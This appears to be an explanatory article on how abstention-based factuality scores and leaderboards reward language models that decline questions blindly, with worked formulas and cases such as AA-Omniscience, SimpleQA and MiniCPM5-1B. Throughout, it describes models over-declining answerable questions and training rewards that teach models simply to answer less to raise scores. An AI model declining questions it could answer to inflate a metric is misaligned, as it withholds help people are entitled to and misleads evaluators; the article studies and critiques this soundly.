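# How Abstention Scores Can Be Gamed by Declining Too Much

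## What an abstention score counts, and what gaming it means

In research on language models, an abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know". Many tests of factual knowledge ask a model short questions with definite answers and now give abstentions some credit, ranking them above false answers. One reason is that language models often state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Another is that ordinary exams reward guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

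A model can avoid false answers by recognising which of its answers would be false, or by declining more questions whether or not it would have got them wrong. Several common scores improve either way. Gaming an abstention score means raising it by declining more, without getting better at recognising one's own errors. The term doesn't imply that anyone intended to inflate the score.

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts the reasons models decline into three groups: the question is ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) wants safety refusals kept out of capability scores because they would muddle the results. But a grader who reads "I can't help with that" may be unable to tell which reason applied,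 so abstention here covers all three.

### Answerable questions and known questions

An answerable question has a definite correct answer, whether or not a given model can give it. A known question is one that the model being tested answers correctly when it has to answer. Kalai and colleagues give an example of a question that is answerable but not known to the model. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

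Benchmarks differ in which of these they test. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, contrast an older dataset, whose questions nobody could answer, with their own, where the model lacks the answer for a specific reason, such as the event happening after its training data ended or the fact being very obscure. Whether a question is answerable depends only on the question, but whether its answer is known also depends on the model, so a list of known questions for one model can't be reused for another.

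A model's knowledge can't be measured directly, so Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, approximate it by sampling several answers to the same question and treating the answer as known when the share of correct samples reaches a threshold. This method can count a lucky guess as knowledge, particularly on multiple-choice tests. It can also count a fact as unknown when the model would produce it only if the question were worded differently.

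### Four outcomes and six scores

Graders can sort responses to a short factual question into four outcomes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hard factual questions, illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct, because it is accurate but less precise than the question required. "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the response is an abstention.

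Of *N* questions, a model gets *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *w* wrong, and declines *d*. Six scores can be calculated from these counts alone. The right-hand column gives their values for a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 40% |
| Attempt rate, or coverage | (*c* + *p* + *w*) / *N* | 70% |
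| Error rate | *w* / *N* | 30% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *c* / (*c* + *p* + *w*) | 57% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N* | +10 |
| Hallucination rate | *w* / (*p* + *w* + *d*) | 50% |

The Omniscience Index, a net score from Jackson and colleagues, runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention adds zero to it. Their hallucination rate has an unusual denominator that excludes correct answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

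Papers use the same or similar names for different measures, which makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is the error rate in the table. So does *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a knowledge graph. On that benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable responses to 38.80% of questions, with hallucination rates of 30.00% and 58.67%. Under the formula of Jackson and colleagues, the same counts give rates of about 49% and 96%. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) adds an "F-score", the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions (47% in the example), which is a different measure from the abstention F1 defined below.

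These scores also differ in how they count an abstention, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Accuracy counts it the same as a wrong answer, the error rate counts it the same as a right answer, and net score puts it exactly halfway between the two. Accuracy on attempted questions leaves abstentions out, so it doesn't show how many questions the model declined.

### What the model would have said

None of the six scores shows whether the model declined the right questions. To judge that, a tester needs to know what the model would have answered on the 30 questions it declined.

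Suppose that a model should decline exactly those questions it would get wrong. Three further measures then make sense:

- Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fell on questions it should have declined.
- Abstention recall is the share of the questions it should have declined that it did decline. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- The over-abstention rate is the number of known questions the model declined, divided by the number of known questions.

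Here is the same model under three assumptions about the missing 30 answers.

| If it had to answer the 30 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Over-abstention | Net score with no abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 30 wrong | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% | −20 |
| 17 right, 13 wrong | 43% | 30% | 36% | 30% | +14 |
| 30 right, 0 wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% | +40 |

The middle row is roughly what declining at random would give, because the model is right on 57% of the questions it attempts, and 57% of 30 is about 17. Abstention raised the net score by 30 points in the top row, from −20 to +10, and lowered it by 30 points in the bottom row. Yet all three rows have the same net score, +10, and the same values for every other figure in the earlier table. The hallucination rate is misleading here. With no partly correct answers, a model that attempts everything has a rate of 100%, so declining these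 30 questions cuts it to 50% in every row, including the one where every abstention was a mistake.

The results for the two models in *KGHaluBench* show this ambiguity in real data. By subtraction from the published shares, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. The shares don't show whether Llama declined questions it would have answered wrong, or could have answered more questions correctly than Gemma but declined some of them.

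Researchers who train a model to abstain can check whether it declines questions it could have answered by comparing it with the version before training. Yang and colleagues cross-tabulate each question by the model's response before and after training (correct, wrong or "I don't know"). Their over-conservativeness score is the share of previously correct questions that the trained model now declines. Their prudence score is the share it declines among questions the model got right neither before nor after training. Zhang and colleagues use a similar table but classify the earlier responses only as correct or wrong. Someone testing a finished product has no earlier version to compare and must get the withheld answers another way, for instance by rerunning the test with abstention forbidden.

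### Labels in place of withheld answers

Most abstention benchmarks take a simpler approach and fix in advance which questions a model should decline. Wen and colleagues set out the resulting confusion matrix, a table that compares what the model should have done with what it did.

| Human label | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | N1 | N2 | N3 |
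| Should decline | (impossible) | N4 | N5 |

They use this to define abstention precision as N5 / (N3 + N5), abstention recall as N5 / (N2 + N4 + N5), and over-abstention as N3 / (N1 + N2 + N3). Their "effective reliability" is the net score, (N1 − N2 − N4) divided by the total.

Wen and colleagues' recall formula is unusual because its denominator includes N2, wrong answers to questions that the model was supposed to answer. AbstentionBench, a widely used collection of 20 datasets, uses the simpler N5 / (N4 + N5), the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, as *TIAR* (2026) reports. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) follow AbstentionBench. Including N2 makes sense if the aim is to measure self-knowledge, since a model that knew its limits would have declined those questions too. But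 declining them moves them to N3, which lowers Wen and colleagues' precision. An answerable question that the model cannot answer therefore lowers either recall or precision, unless the model happens to get it right. If the labels came from the model's own forced answers, N2 would be empty and the two versions of recall would agree.

Measures of over-abstention differ in the same way. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* divides by the number of answerable questions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) divides by the number of questions that the same model had answered correctly in a reference condition, so that it isn't penalised for declining questions it could not answer anyway. If all 100 questions in the worked example are answerable, the model in the top row has an over-abstention rate of 30% by the answerable standard and 0% by the known standard.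 The survey by Wen and colleagues treats Yang's over-conservativeness score as another name for its own measure, although Yang's score depends on what the model knew and the survey's measure depends on a human label.

The meaning of "precision" depends on which outcome counts as positive. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) treats a correct answer as the positive case, so its precision measures the accuracy of the answers given, not the quality of the abstentions.

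### Why a score can rise without self-knowledge

Testers want evidence of knowledge-awareness, the ability to tell, question by question, whether one's own answer would be right. Şenol and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologists Nelson and Narens between monitoring, which is assessing what one knows, and control, which is acting on that assessment. A count of abstentions records only the action, so it treats a model that declines because it has detected a likely error the same as one that declines out of general reticence.

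Zhang and colleagues compare two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first has an error rate of 0.05% and an accuracy of 4.95%, while the second has an error rate of 8% and an accuracy of 72%. Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They add that withholding answers at random lowers the error rate without improving any decision.

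The problem predates the current benchmarks. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, and noted that "a model is perfectly truthful if it answers 'No comment' for every question". They counted "no comment" as true even when the model in some sense knew the answer, because they had no systematic way to tell when it did. So they also scored informativeness. "I have no comment" always earned full marks for truth, but its informativeness score was 0.1 out of 1 on a question with an answer and 1 on a question without one, such as who won the 2032 presidential election.

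With its default prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions, and answers both true and informative to 18.2%. When a "helpful" prompt instructed it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, true answers rose to 58.1%, but answers both true and informative rose only to 21.4%. More than 34 of the almost 38 points gained in truthfulness therefore came from answers that gave little or no information. These figures are for 2021 models and are now out of date.

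### Three ways to arrive at an inflated score

A developer may tune a model for the score, and this could take little effort. A few lines of instruction in TruthfulQA's helpful prompt nearly tripled the truthfulness figure. Lin and colleagues wrote the prompt to encourage truthfulness, not to game the score, and they published the number that shows its limits.

Training may teach a model to decline too much even when nobody intends it. TruthRL, a training method that Zhang and colleagues examine, uses net score as the reward, giving a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This reward can teach a model to spot its errors, but it can also teach it simply to answer less. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained to abstain tend to end up within a narrow, conservative range of attempt rates.

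A model may also benefit by accident because it is cautious, or merely unhelpful, for unrelated reasons. On TruthfulQA, the smallest UnifiedQA model, with 60 million parameters, was truthful on 58.0% of questions, level with GPT-3 under the helpful prompt, but only 8.0% of its answers were both true and informative. According to Lin and colleagues, the UnifiedQA models probably scored low on informativeness because they had earlier been trained on question-answering tasks with a different format.

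The three cases call for different remedies, and a score alone cannot distinguish them. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra had the best abstention F1 (0.618) and the best accuracy on attempted questions (54%), but it also declined 63% of the time when the correct answer was among the options. Some of its lead looks earned, because its abstentions rose the most, by 11 points, when the researchers removed the correct answer. The results do not explain why it declines so often.

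## Declining every question

The simplest way to raise an abstention score is to decline every question. A hypothetical model that always replies "I don't know" has no correct, partly correct or wrong answers, so *c*, *p* and *w* are all 0 and *d* equals *N*. The table shows the result of putting these counts into each formula, where *q* is the share of questions the model should decline, as determined by either human labels or the model's own forced answers.

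| Score | Calculation | Always-abstaining model | Place in the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 / *N* | 0% | worst |
| Attempt rate | 0 / *N* | 0% | lowest |
| Error rate | 0 / *N* | 0% | best |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 0 / 0 | undefined | none |
| Net score | 100 × (0 − 0) / *N* | 0 | midpoint |
| Hallucination rate | 0 / (0 + 0 + *N*) | 0% | best |
| Abstention recall | *qN* / *qN* | 100% | best |
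| Abstention precision | *qN* / *N* | *q* | depends on the test |
| Abstention F1 | 2*q* / (1 + *q*) | 75% if *q* is 60% | depends on the test |
| Over-abstention rate | all known questions declined | 100% | worst |

A model that declines every question gets a perfect error rate, hallucination rate, abstention recall and TruthfulQA truthfulness score. Its accuracy and over-abstention rate are as bad as they can be. Its accuracy on attempted questions is undefined because it attempted none, so anyone sorting a leaderboard by that metric must either leave the model out or make up a number.

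Less obviously, declining every question can raise F1. The model in the earlier worked example declined 30 of 100 questions. In the most favourable case it should have declined 60, and its F1 was 67%. A copy of the same model that declined all 100 would have a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 75%. The copy's lead is larger in the other two cases, where it scores 60% against 36% and 46% against 0%. F1 balances precision against recall, but declining every question guarantees 100% recall and makes precision equal to *q*, which is large on a hard test.

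Whether a net score of 0 is good depends on how everyone else does.

### Fourth place out of 36

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, published AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. Trial runs on models from several leading labs kept the set difficult. Models answered without a search engine or any other help.

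The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer alone, and tells the model to make clear when it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because this is better than a wrong answer. A model that declines is therefore following the prompt. A second model grades each response and is instructed to treat hedged guesses leniently. One example asks who came up with the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (the answer is Carl Ginet). If a model says it doesn't know but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, its response counts as an abstention, and the names don't earn a reward or a penalty.

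Jackson and colleagues, like Kalai and colleagues, object to tests that reward guessing. At the launch, they accepted that guessing does little harm in coding, where a failed attempt can still be useful, but argued that a model should never make up a fact.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from all 6,000 questions would have come fourth, ahead of 33 of the models tested.

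They add that the case is rare in practice. The lowest attempt rate they saw was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. They don't name the model at 42%, but their other figures suggest it was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Those rates imply wrong answers on about 22% of questions, so Haiku gave right or wrong answers to about 38%, and partial answers could make up the rest of the 42%. Its net score would then be about −6, so even the model with the lowest attempt rate would have gained about six points by declining every question.

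The proposed remedy is to halve the penalty for a wrong answer, from 1 point to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that declined everything would stay at 0. Most models would outscore the one that always declines, but the lower penalty would also encourage guessing. With a penalty of *k*, a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*), which is one in two under the current penalty and one in three under the proposed one.

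Halving the penalty would also change the ranking of real models. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Its calculated score is about −10 under the current rule, compared with about −6 for Haiku. Halving the penalty would raise GPT-5 to about +14 and Haiku to about +5. A change meant to reduce excessive abstention would therefore favour the model that guesses more, although the benchmark was built to discourage guessing.

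A model that declined every question would score zero, which would soon have dropped it one place to fifth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models had positive scores, led by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 13.

### MiniCPM5-1B

Six months after the launch, a real model behaved much like the imaginary one. In May 2026, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, which has one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is very small by current standards. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it declined "the vast majority" of AA-Omniscience questions and had a net score of −1. Other models under two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89.

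MiniCPM5-1B beat every other model, regardless of size, on the hallucination ranking. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 17%, from xAI's Grok 4.20. By September, MiniCPM5-1B was first on the leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' original question set at 1%, and the next two models were at 12% and 13%.

These two figures leave little room for knowledge. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% means wrong answers on at most 1.5% of questions, and a net score that rounds to −1 means that right answers were rarer still. The model therefore got fewer than 1% of the questions right, or fewer than 60 out of 6,000. It also got more wrong than right among those it did answer. (Artificial Analysis changed the grading model between the two dates, so the bound is approximate.)

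The same kind of arithmetic applies to its rivals. A net score of −85 means that wrong answers exceed right ones by 85% of all questions, so accuracy is at most 7.5% and the hallucination rate is at least 85%.

| Model | Net score | Accuracy (calculated) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | −1 | under 1% | 1% (published) |
| Exaone 4.0 1.2B | −83 | at most 8.5% | at least 83% (calculated) |
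| MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B | −85 | at most 7.5% | at least 85% (calculated) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | −89 | at most 5.5% | at least 89% (calculated) |

None of these models can answer many of the benchmark's questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B scores more than 80 points above the other three almost entirely because it declines more often. Any of the other three could have closed most of that gap by declining more, with no new ability. If Qwen3.5 0.8B withheld nine answers in ten at random, its expected net score would rise from −89 to about −9.

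### What declining added to the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of its benchmark scores. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, released in January 2026, gives AA-Omniscience's accuracy and hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each. The index uses 1 minus the hallucination rate, so a model that declined every question would get 6.25 points.

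MiniCPM5-1B scored 17.9 on that version, and Artificial Analysis made this its headline result. By calculation, 0.99 × 6.25, or about 6.2 of the 17.9 points, came from not hallucinating. That is more than a third of the total. Accuracy on the same 6,000 questions contributed less than 0.1. (The point contributions in the rest of this section are calculations of the same kind, from published weights and rates.)

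The comparison with the lab's previous small model, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, is starker. That model scored 12.7, so Artificial Analysis credited the new one with a gain of 5.3 points from about 23% fewer parameters. But the older model's hallucination rate was at least 85%, so it can have received no more than about 0.9 points from the hallucination component. The new model's advantage on that component was at least 5.2 points, nearly the whole gain. On the rest of the index combined, the two models were about level or the older one was ahead.

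MiniCPM5-1B's 1.6-point lead over Qwen3.5 2B, a model with twice as many parameters, also looks fragile. MiniCPM5-1B could have been ahead on the remaining components only if Qwen3.5 2B had a hallucination rate of about 27% or less, which would have been among the best on the leaderboard at the time.

Six points is a lot for a model with mostly low scores. LLMBase's *MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning)*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis' data, lists 1.4% on a scientific coding test, 4.7% on reasoning over long documents and 0.0% on a set of hard terminal tasks. The model did better on a simulated telecom support task, scoring 82.5%.

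Version 4.0 rewarded declining even at the top of the table. VentureBeat reported that when it came out, Gemini 3 Pro led on net score with 13, from an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those rates gave it about 4.1 index points. Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% and 58%, got about 5.3. Both would have scored higher on the index by answering nothing, since a model that always abstains gets 6.25. With equal weights, a model beats that baseline only if its accuracy is higher than its hallucination rate, which is a stricter condition than having more right answers than wrong ones. The index therefore rewarded blanket declining more than net score did, although both used the same test and responses.

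Later versions changed the balance between accuracy and non-hallucination. In June, version 4.1 weighted them at 8% and 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, version 4.2 raised the weights to 10% and 5%, and they are the same in version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The last column of the table applies each version's weights to Gemini 3 Pro's rates from January.

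| Index version | Accuracy weight | Non-hallucination weight | Points for declining everything | Points for 54% accuracy, 88% hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25 | 4.1 |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 (since September 2026) | 10% | 5% | 5 | 6.0 |

A model that declines every question used to earn half of the points available from AA-Omniscience and now earns a third. To score higher than that now, a model's accuracy must be more than half its hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro's January figures would meet this condition.

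Version 4.1 came out three weeks after the post on MiniCPM5-1B, but Artificial Analysis did not connect the two in its announcement. It described the reweighting as a shift towards agentic tasks, in which a model carries out multi-step work with tools. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) cited more realistic tasks and a larger share of private test questions, to make the index harder for labs to game. Private questions stop a lab from training on the answers, but they don't prevent blanket declining, which requires no knowledge of the questions.

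### Two readings of the same score

Artificial Analysis wrote that the score was "earned by abstaining rather than hallucinating". It called abstaining instead of guessing "the more honest posture" and noted that the benchmark gives credit for it.

In a discussion on the page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user asked why such a small model was beating the best commercial ones with a hallucination rate close to zero, and whether this was a mistake. The user also called the model almost ideal for retrieving knowledge and offered to add the record to its description. The developers replied that many of the questions are beyond a model of this size, and that such a model can get a high non-hallucination rate by refusing often, without retrieving or working out any correct answers. They wrote that the score "can sometimes reward conservative behavior"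 and that readers should interpret it together with the answer rate, accuracy and other benchmarks. They had left the result out of the model's description for that reason.

OpenBMB turned down an offer to advertise its model's win in the hallucination ranking. A lab that had tuned its model to win would presumably have accepted, so this is poor evidence of deliberate gaming. But OpenBMB's decision doesn't explain how the model came to decline so often.

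Artificial Analysis is right to see some value in this behaviour. Models of similar size that do answer get at most 8.5% right, so if MiniCPM5-1B would be about as accurate, more than nine in ten of its abstentions spared the user a false answer. Someone who can't check the answers is better off with this model than with one that makes them up.

The developers' account explains the score better, since declining 98% of the questions blindly would have produced nearly the same figures. If MiniCPM5-1B could have answered 5% of the questions correctly when forced to answer, it declined more than four-fifths of the ones it knew, because it got fewer than 1% right. A model that could tell which answers it knew would not have done that. The 5% is a guess, and Artificial Analysis's results can't be used to check it, because the benchmark is run once per model, with abstention allowed. Nothing in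 the score is evidence of knowledge-awareness, and the few attempts are mild evidence against it, since more of them were wrong than right.

The problem with net score is clearer in OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters and came out in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29% of the questions, with an accuracy of 8%, a non-hallucination rate of 78% that was again "earned by abstaining", and a net score of −12. It answered at least eight times as many questions correctly as MiniCPM5-1B, but its net score was 11 points worse. Only a little more than a quarter of its attempts were right, so on average each attempt lowered its score. A developer who looked only at net score would conclude that the newer model should answer fewer questions.

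MiniCPM5-2B's larger rivals scored lower on that measure. Qwen3.5 9B had twice its accuracy, at 16%, but scored −53. Both models scored 15 on version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index, though Artificial Analysis estimated the Qwen score. AA-Omniscience contributed about 4.7 of those points for MiniCPM5-2B and about 2.5 for Qwen3.5 9B, and would have contributed 5 for a model that always abstained.

### Whether it still pays at the frontier

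In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology, it removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, then added new questions and corrected others. The formulas are unchanged, though the Omniscience Index is now called the net score. Because the questions differ, scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

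Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting as the leader in early December, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Other settings of the same model come second and third, with 65 and 64. A score of 0 would have placed fourth a year earlier but is now 67 points behind the leader. This change is not only due to the differences between version 1.1 and the original, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already led with 44 on the old questions in September, according to the board for Jackson and colleagues' first version.

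Declining every question is a bad strategy on net score for models this good, because they get more answers right than wrong. Withholding answers at random pulls the expected score towards zero, which helps only a model that gets more wrong than right.

The hallucination rate has no such protection. Claude Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it is wrong on about 12% of questions, and since it fails to get 21% right, its hallucination rate is about 57%. If it declined nine in ten questions at random, its accuracy would fall to about 8%, its net score to about 7, and its Intelligence Index points from AA-Omniscience from about 10 to under 6. But its hallucination rate would improve to about 1.3%, close to MiniCPM5-1B's.

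The current hallucination ranking can't rule out that its leaders did well partly by declining too much. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share first place on Artificial Analysis' board at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%, and it must have declined or only partly answered about a third of the questions or more. That could reflect a very good sense of which answers would be wrong, or a general reluctance to answer combined with a lot of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, is third at 8%. A model that declined every question would rank above all three.

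## How a test's difficulty and question mix reward blind declining

Declining at random raises a model's net score only if the model gets more questions wrong than right, so whether it helps depends on how hard the test is for that model. Adding unanswerable questions makes the test harder and also raises the abstention F1 of a model that declines everything.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model would get a share *r* of the questions right if it had to answer all of them, and that no answers are partly correct. It answers a random share *s* and declines the rest. On average it gets *s* × *r* of the questions right and *s* × (1 − *r*) wrong, so its expected net score is

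100 × *s* × (2*r* − 1).

Every random abstention raises the expected score if *r* is below one half, because the bracket is then negative, and lowers it if *r* is above one half. The table shows the effect at five levels of difficulty and includes a model with perfect self-knowledge, which declines exactly the questions it would get wrong.

| Right if it answers everything | Net score, answers everything | Declines 90% at random | Declines everything | Declines only its errors |
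|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | −8 | 0 | +10 |
| 30% | −40 | −4 | 0 | +30 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| 70% | +40 | +4 | 0 | +70 |
| 90% | +80 | +8 | 0 | +90 |

In the top row, perfect self-knowledge raises the score by 90 points, from −80 to +10. A model can gain 80 of those points by declining every question. At 30% right, declining everything gains 40 of the 70 available points. From 50% upwards it gains none, so any gain from abstaining has to come from choosing well which questions to decline. A rise in net score is therefore much better evidence of self-knowledge on an easy test than on a hard one.

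A heavier penalty raises the break-even point. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, it is *k* / (1 + *k*), which is also the probability of being right above which a single guess is worthwhile. With a nine-point penalty, blind declining helps any model that is right less than nine times in ten.

### Why so many tests are hard

Test builders look for questions that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't separate them. Trial runs kept AA-Omniscience difficult in this way. For SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, human trainers wrote each question and then read answers to it from four OpenAI models, nearly always versions of GPT-4 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). An explicit rule required the trainer to write a different question if none of the four was wrong.

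In an invented example of such a filter, four models each get 70% of the trainers' first drafts right. If their errors are independent, all four are right on 24% of the drafts, and removing those lowers each model's accuracy to about 61%. If the four always fail on the same questions, the filter leaves only those questions, and accuracy falls to zero. Versions of GPT-4 probably share many errors, so their real accuracy after filtering should be well below 61%.

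The filter could have produced a test that was hard only for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which did poorly too. The results below are from 2024 and long out of date, but they show how a hard test affects scores. The net scores are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Attempted | Correct | Net score | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 90.8% | 42.7% | −5.4 | 44.8 |
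| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 28.9% | −7.2 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 23.5% | −13.4 | 29.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.0% | 5.7% | −13.6 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24.7% | 5.1% | −14.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 38.2% | −22.6 | 38.4 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 71.5% | 8.1% | −55.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.1% | 8.6% | −81.9 | 8.6 |

All eight net scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would have come first. Claude 3 Haiku is eight points ahead of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o answered more than seven times as many questions correctly and was right more often when it answered (38% against 21%). Haiku's lead comes entirely from attempting a quarter as many questions. If GPT-4o had declined questions at random until it attempted as few as Haiku, its expected net score would have been about −5.6, second only to o1-preview.

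SimpleQA and *Chinese SimpleQA* both use the F-score as a summary figure, and blind declining can't raise it. If a model answers a random share *s* of the questions and gets a share *r* of those right, its expected F-score is about 2*sr* / (1 + *s*), which is highest when it answers everything. The F-score can reward guessing instead. Wei and colleagues, who credit the point to Adam Kalai, show that a guess with at least an even chance of being right always raises the F-score. Their formula implies that the threshold is even lower, at half the model's current F-score, so GPT-4o would have gained from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right.

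To stop this guessing, Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty *p* for each wrong answer, which they say gives a single number without a loophole. But on a test this hard, a penalty rewards declining every question. With *p* = 9, their example, the two models that attempted the fewest questions would lead the table, Claude 3 Sonnet with −168 and Haiku with −171. A model that always abstained would beat both by more than 160 points.

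Once models improve enough to pass the break-even point, test builders tend to bring in harder questions. Wei and colleagues, for example, offered SimpleQA as a harder alternative to two older question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as a possible replacement for them because models had nearly solved both. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, then cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, balancing the topics and removing duplicates and wrong labels. They also aimed to make the set more challenging.

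Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on the new set, 55.6. A model can reach that score only by getting more answers right than wrong, and Gemini's net score works out to at least +11. Blind declining would have lowered that net score, but weaker models could still have gained from it on the same 1,000 questions. A hard test can therefore reward blanket declining in small models long after the best models have stopped benefiting from it.

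### Adding questions that nobody can answer

Many abstention tests mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which no model can get right. If a share *u* is unanswerable, *r* can't exceed 1 − *u*. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that always answers has a net score of zero even if it gets every answerable question right.

Abstention F1 depends on the mix more directly. Declining everything gives an F1 of 2*u* / (1 + *u*), as before, while declining a random share *d* gives about 2*ud* / (*u* + *d*), which grows with *d* for every value of *u*. F1 therefore has no break-even point, unlike net score, and a model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart always does best by declining all of them. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves more generally that a classifier with no information about the examples gets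 its highest expected F1 by labelling every example positive.

| Share of unanswerable questions | F1, declines half at random | F1, declines everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 18% |
| 31% (SelfAware) | 38% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 64% | 95% |

SelfAware, a dataset that Zhangyue Yin and colleagues released in 2023, mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones, such as philosophical puzzles and matters of taste. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that three annotators agreed that 1,032 of 2,858 candidate questions were unanswerable, and that the dataset also has 2,337 answerable questions. These come from three existing datasets and were chosen because they are close in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Declining all 3,369 questions gives an F1 of 2 × 1,032 / (3,369 + 1,032), or 46.9%.

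That score of 46.9% would have been respectable in 2023. A Korean-language blog post with the paper's title, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know*, transcribes F1 scores for 16 models that received a written instruction about unanswerable questions. Ten scored below 46.9%, and Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 46.89%. Four others, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at 54.12%, were less than eight points above 46.9%. GPT-4 reached 75.47%, and human volunteers reached 84.93%.

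The ten low scores don't prove that those models were worse than a coin toss at spotting unanswerable questions. LLaMA-13B's 30.12% is about what a model would get by declining 30% of the questions at random, but a somewhat selective model that rarely declines could also get that score. Scores well above 46.9%, such as GPT-4's, are more informative. Blind declining can't be expected to produce them, so GPT-4 must have been telling answerable and unanswerable questions apart.

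Researchers still use SelfAware, sometimes with a measure that is easier to inflate than F1. *Abstain-R1*, for example, follows an earlier paper in reporting only abstention recall on this dataset.

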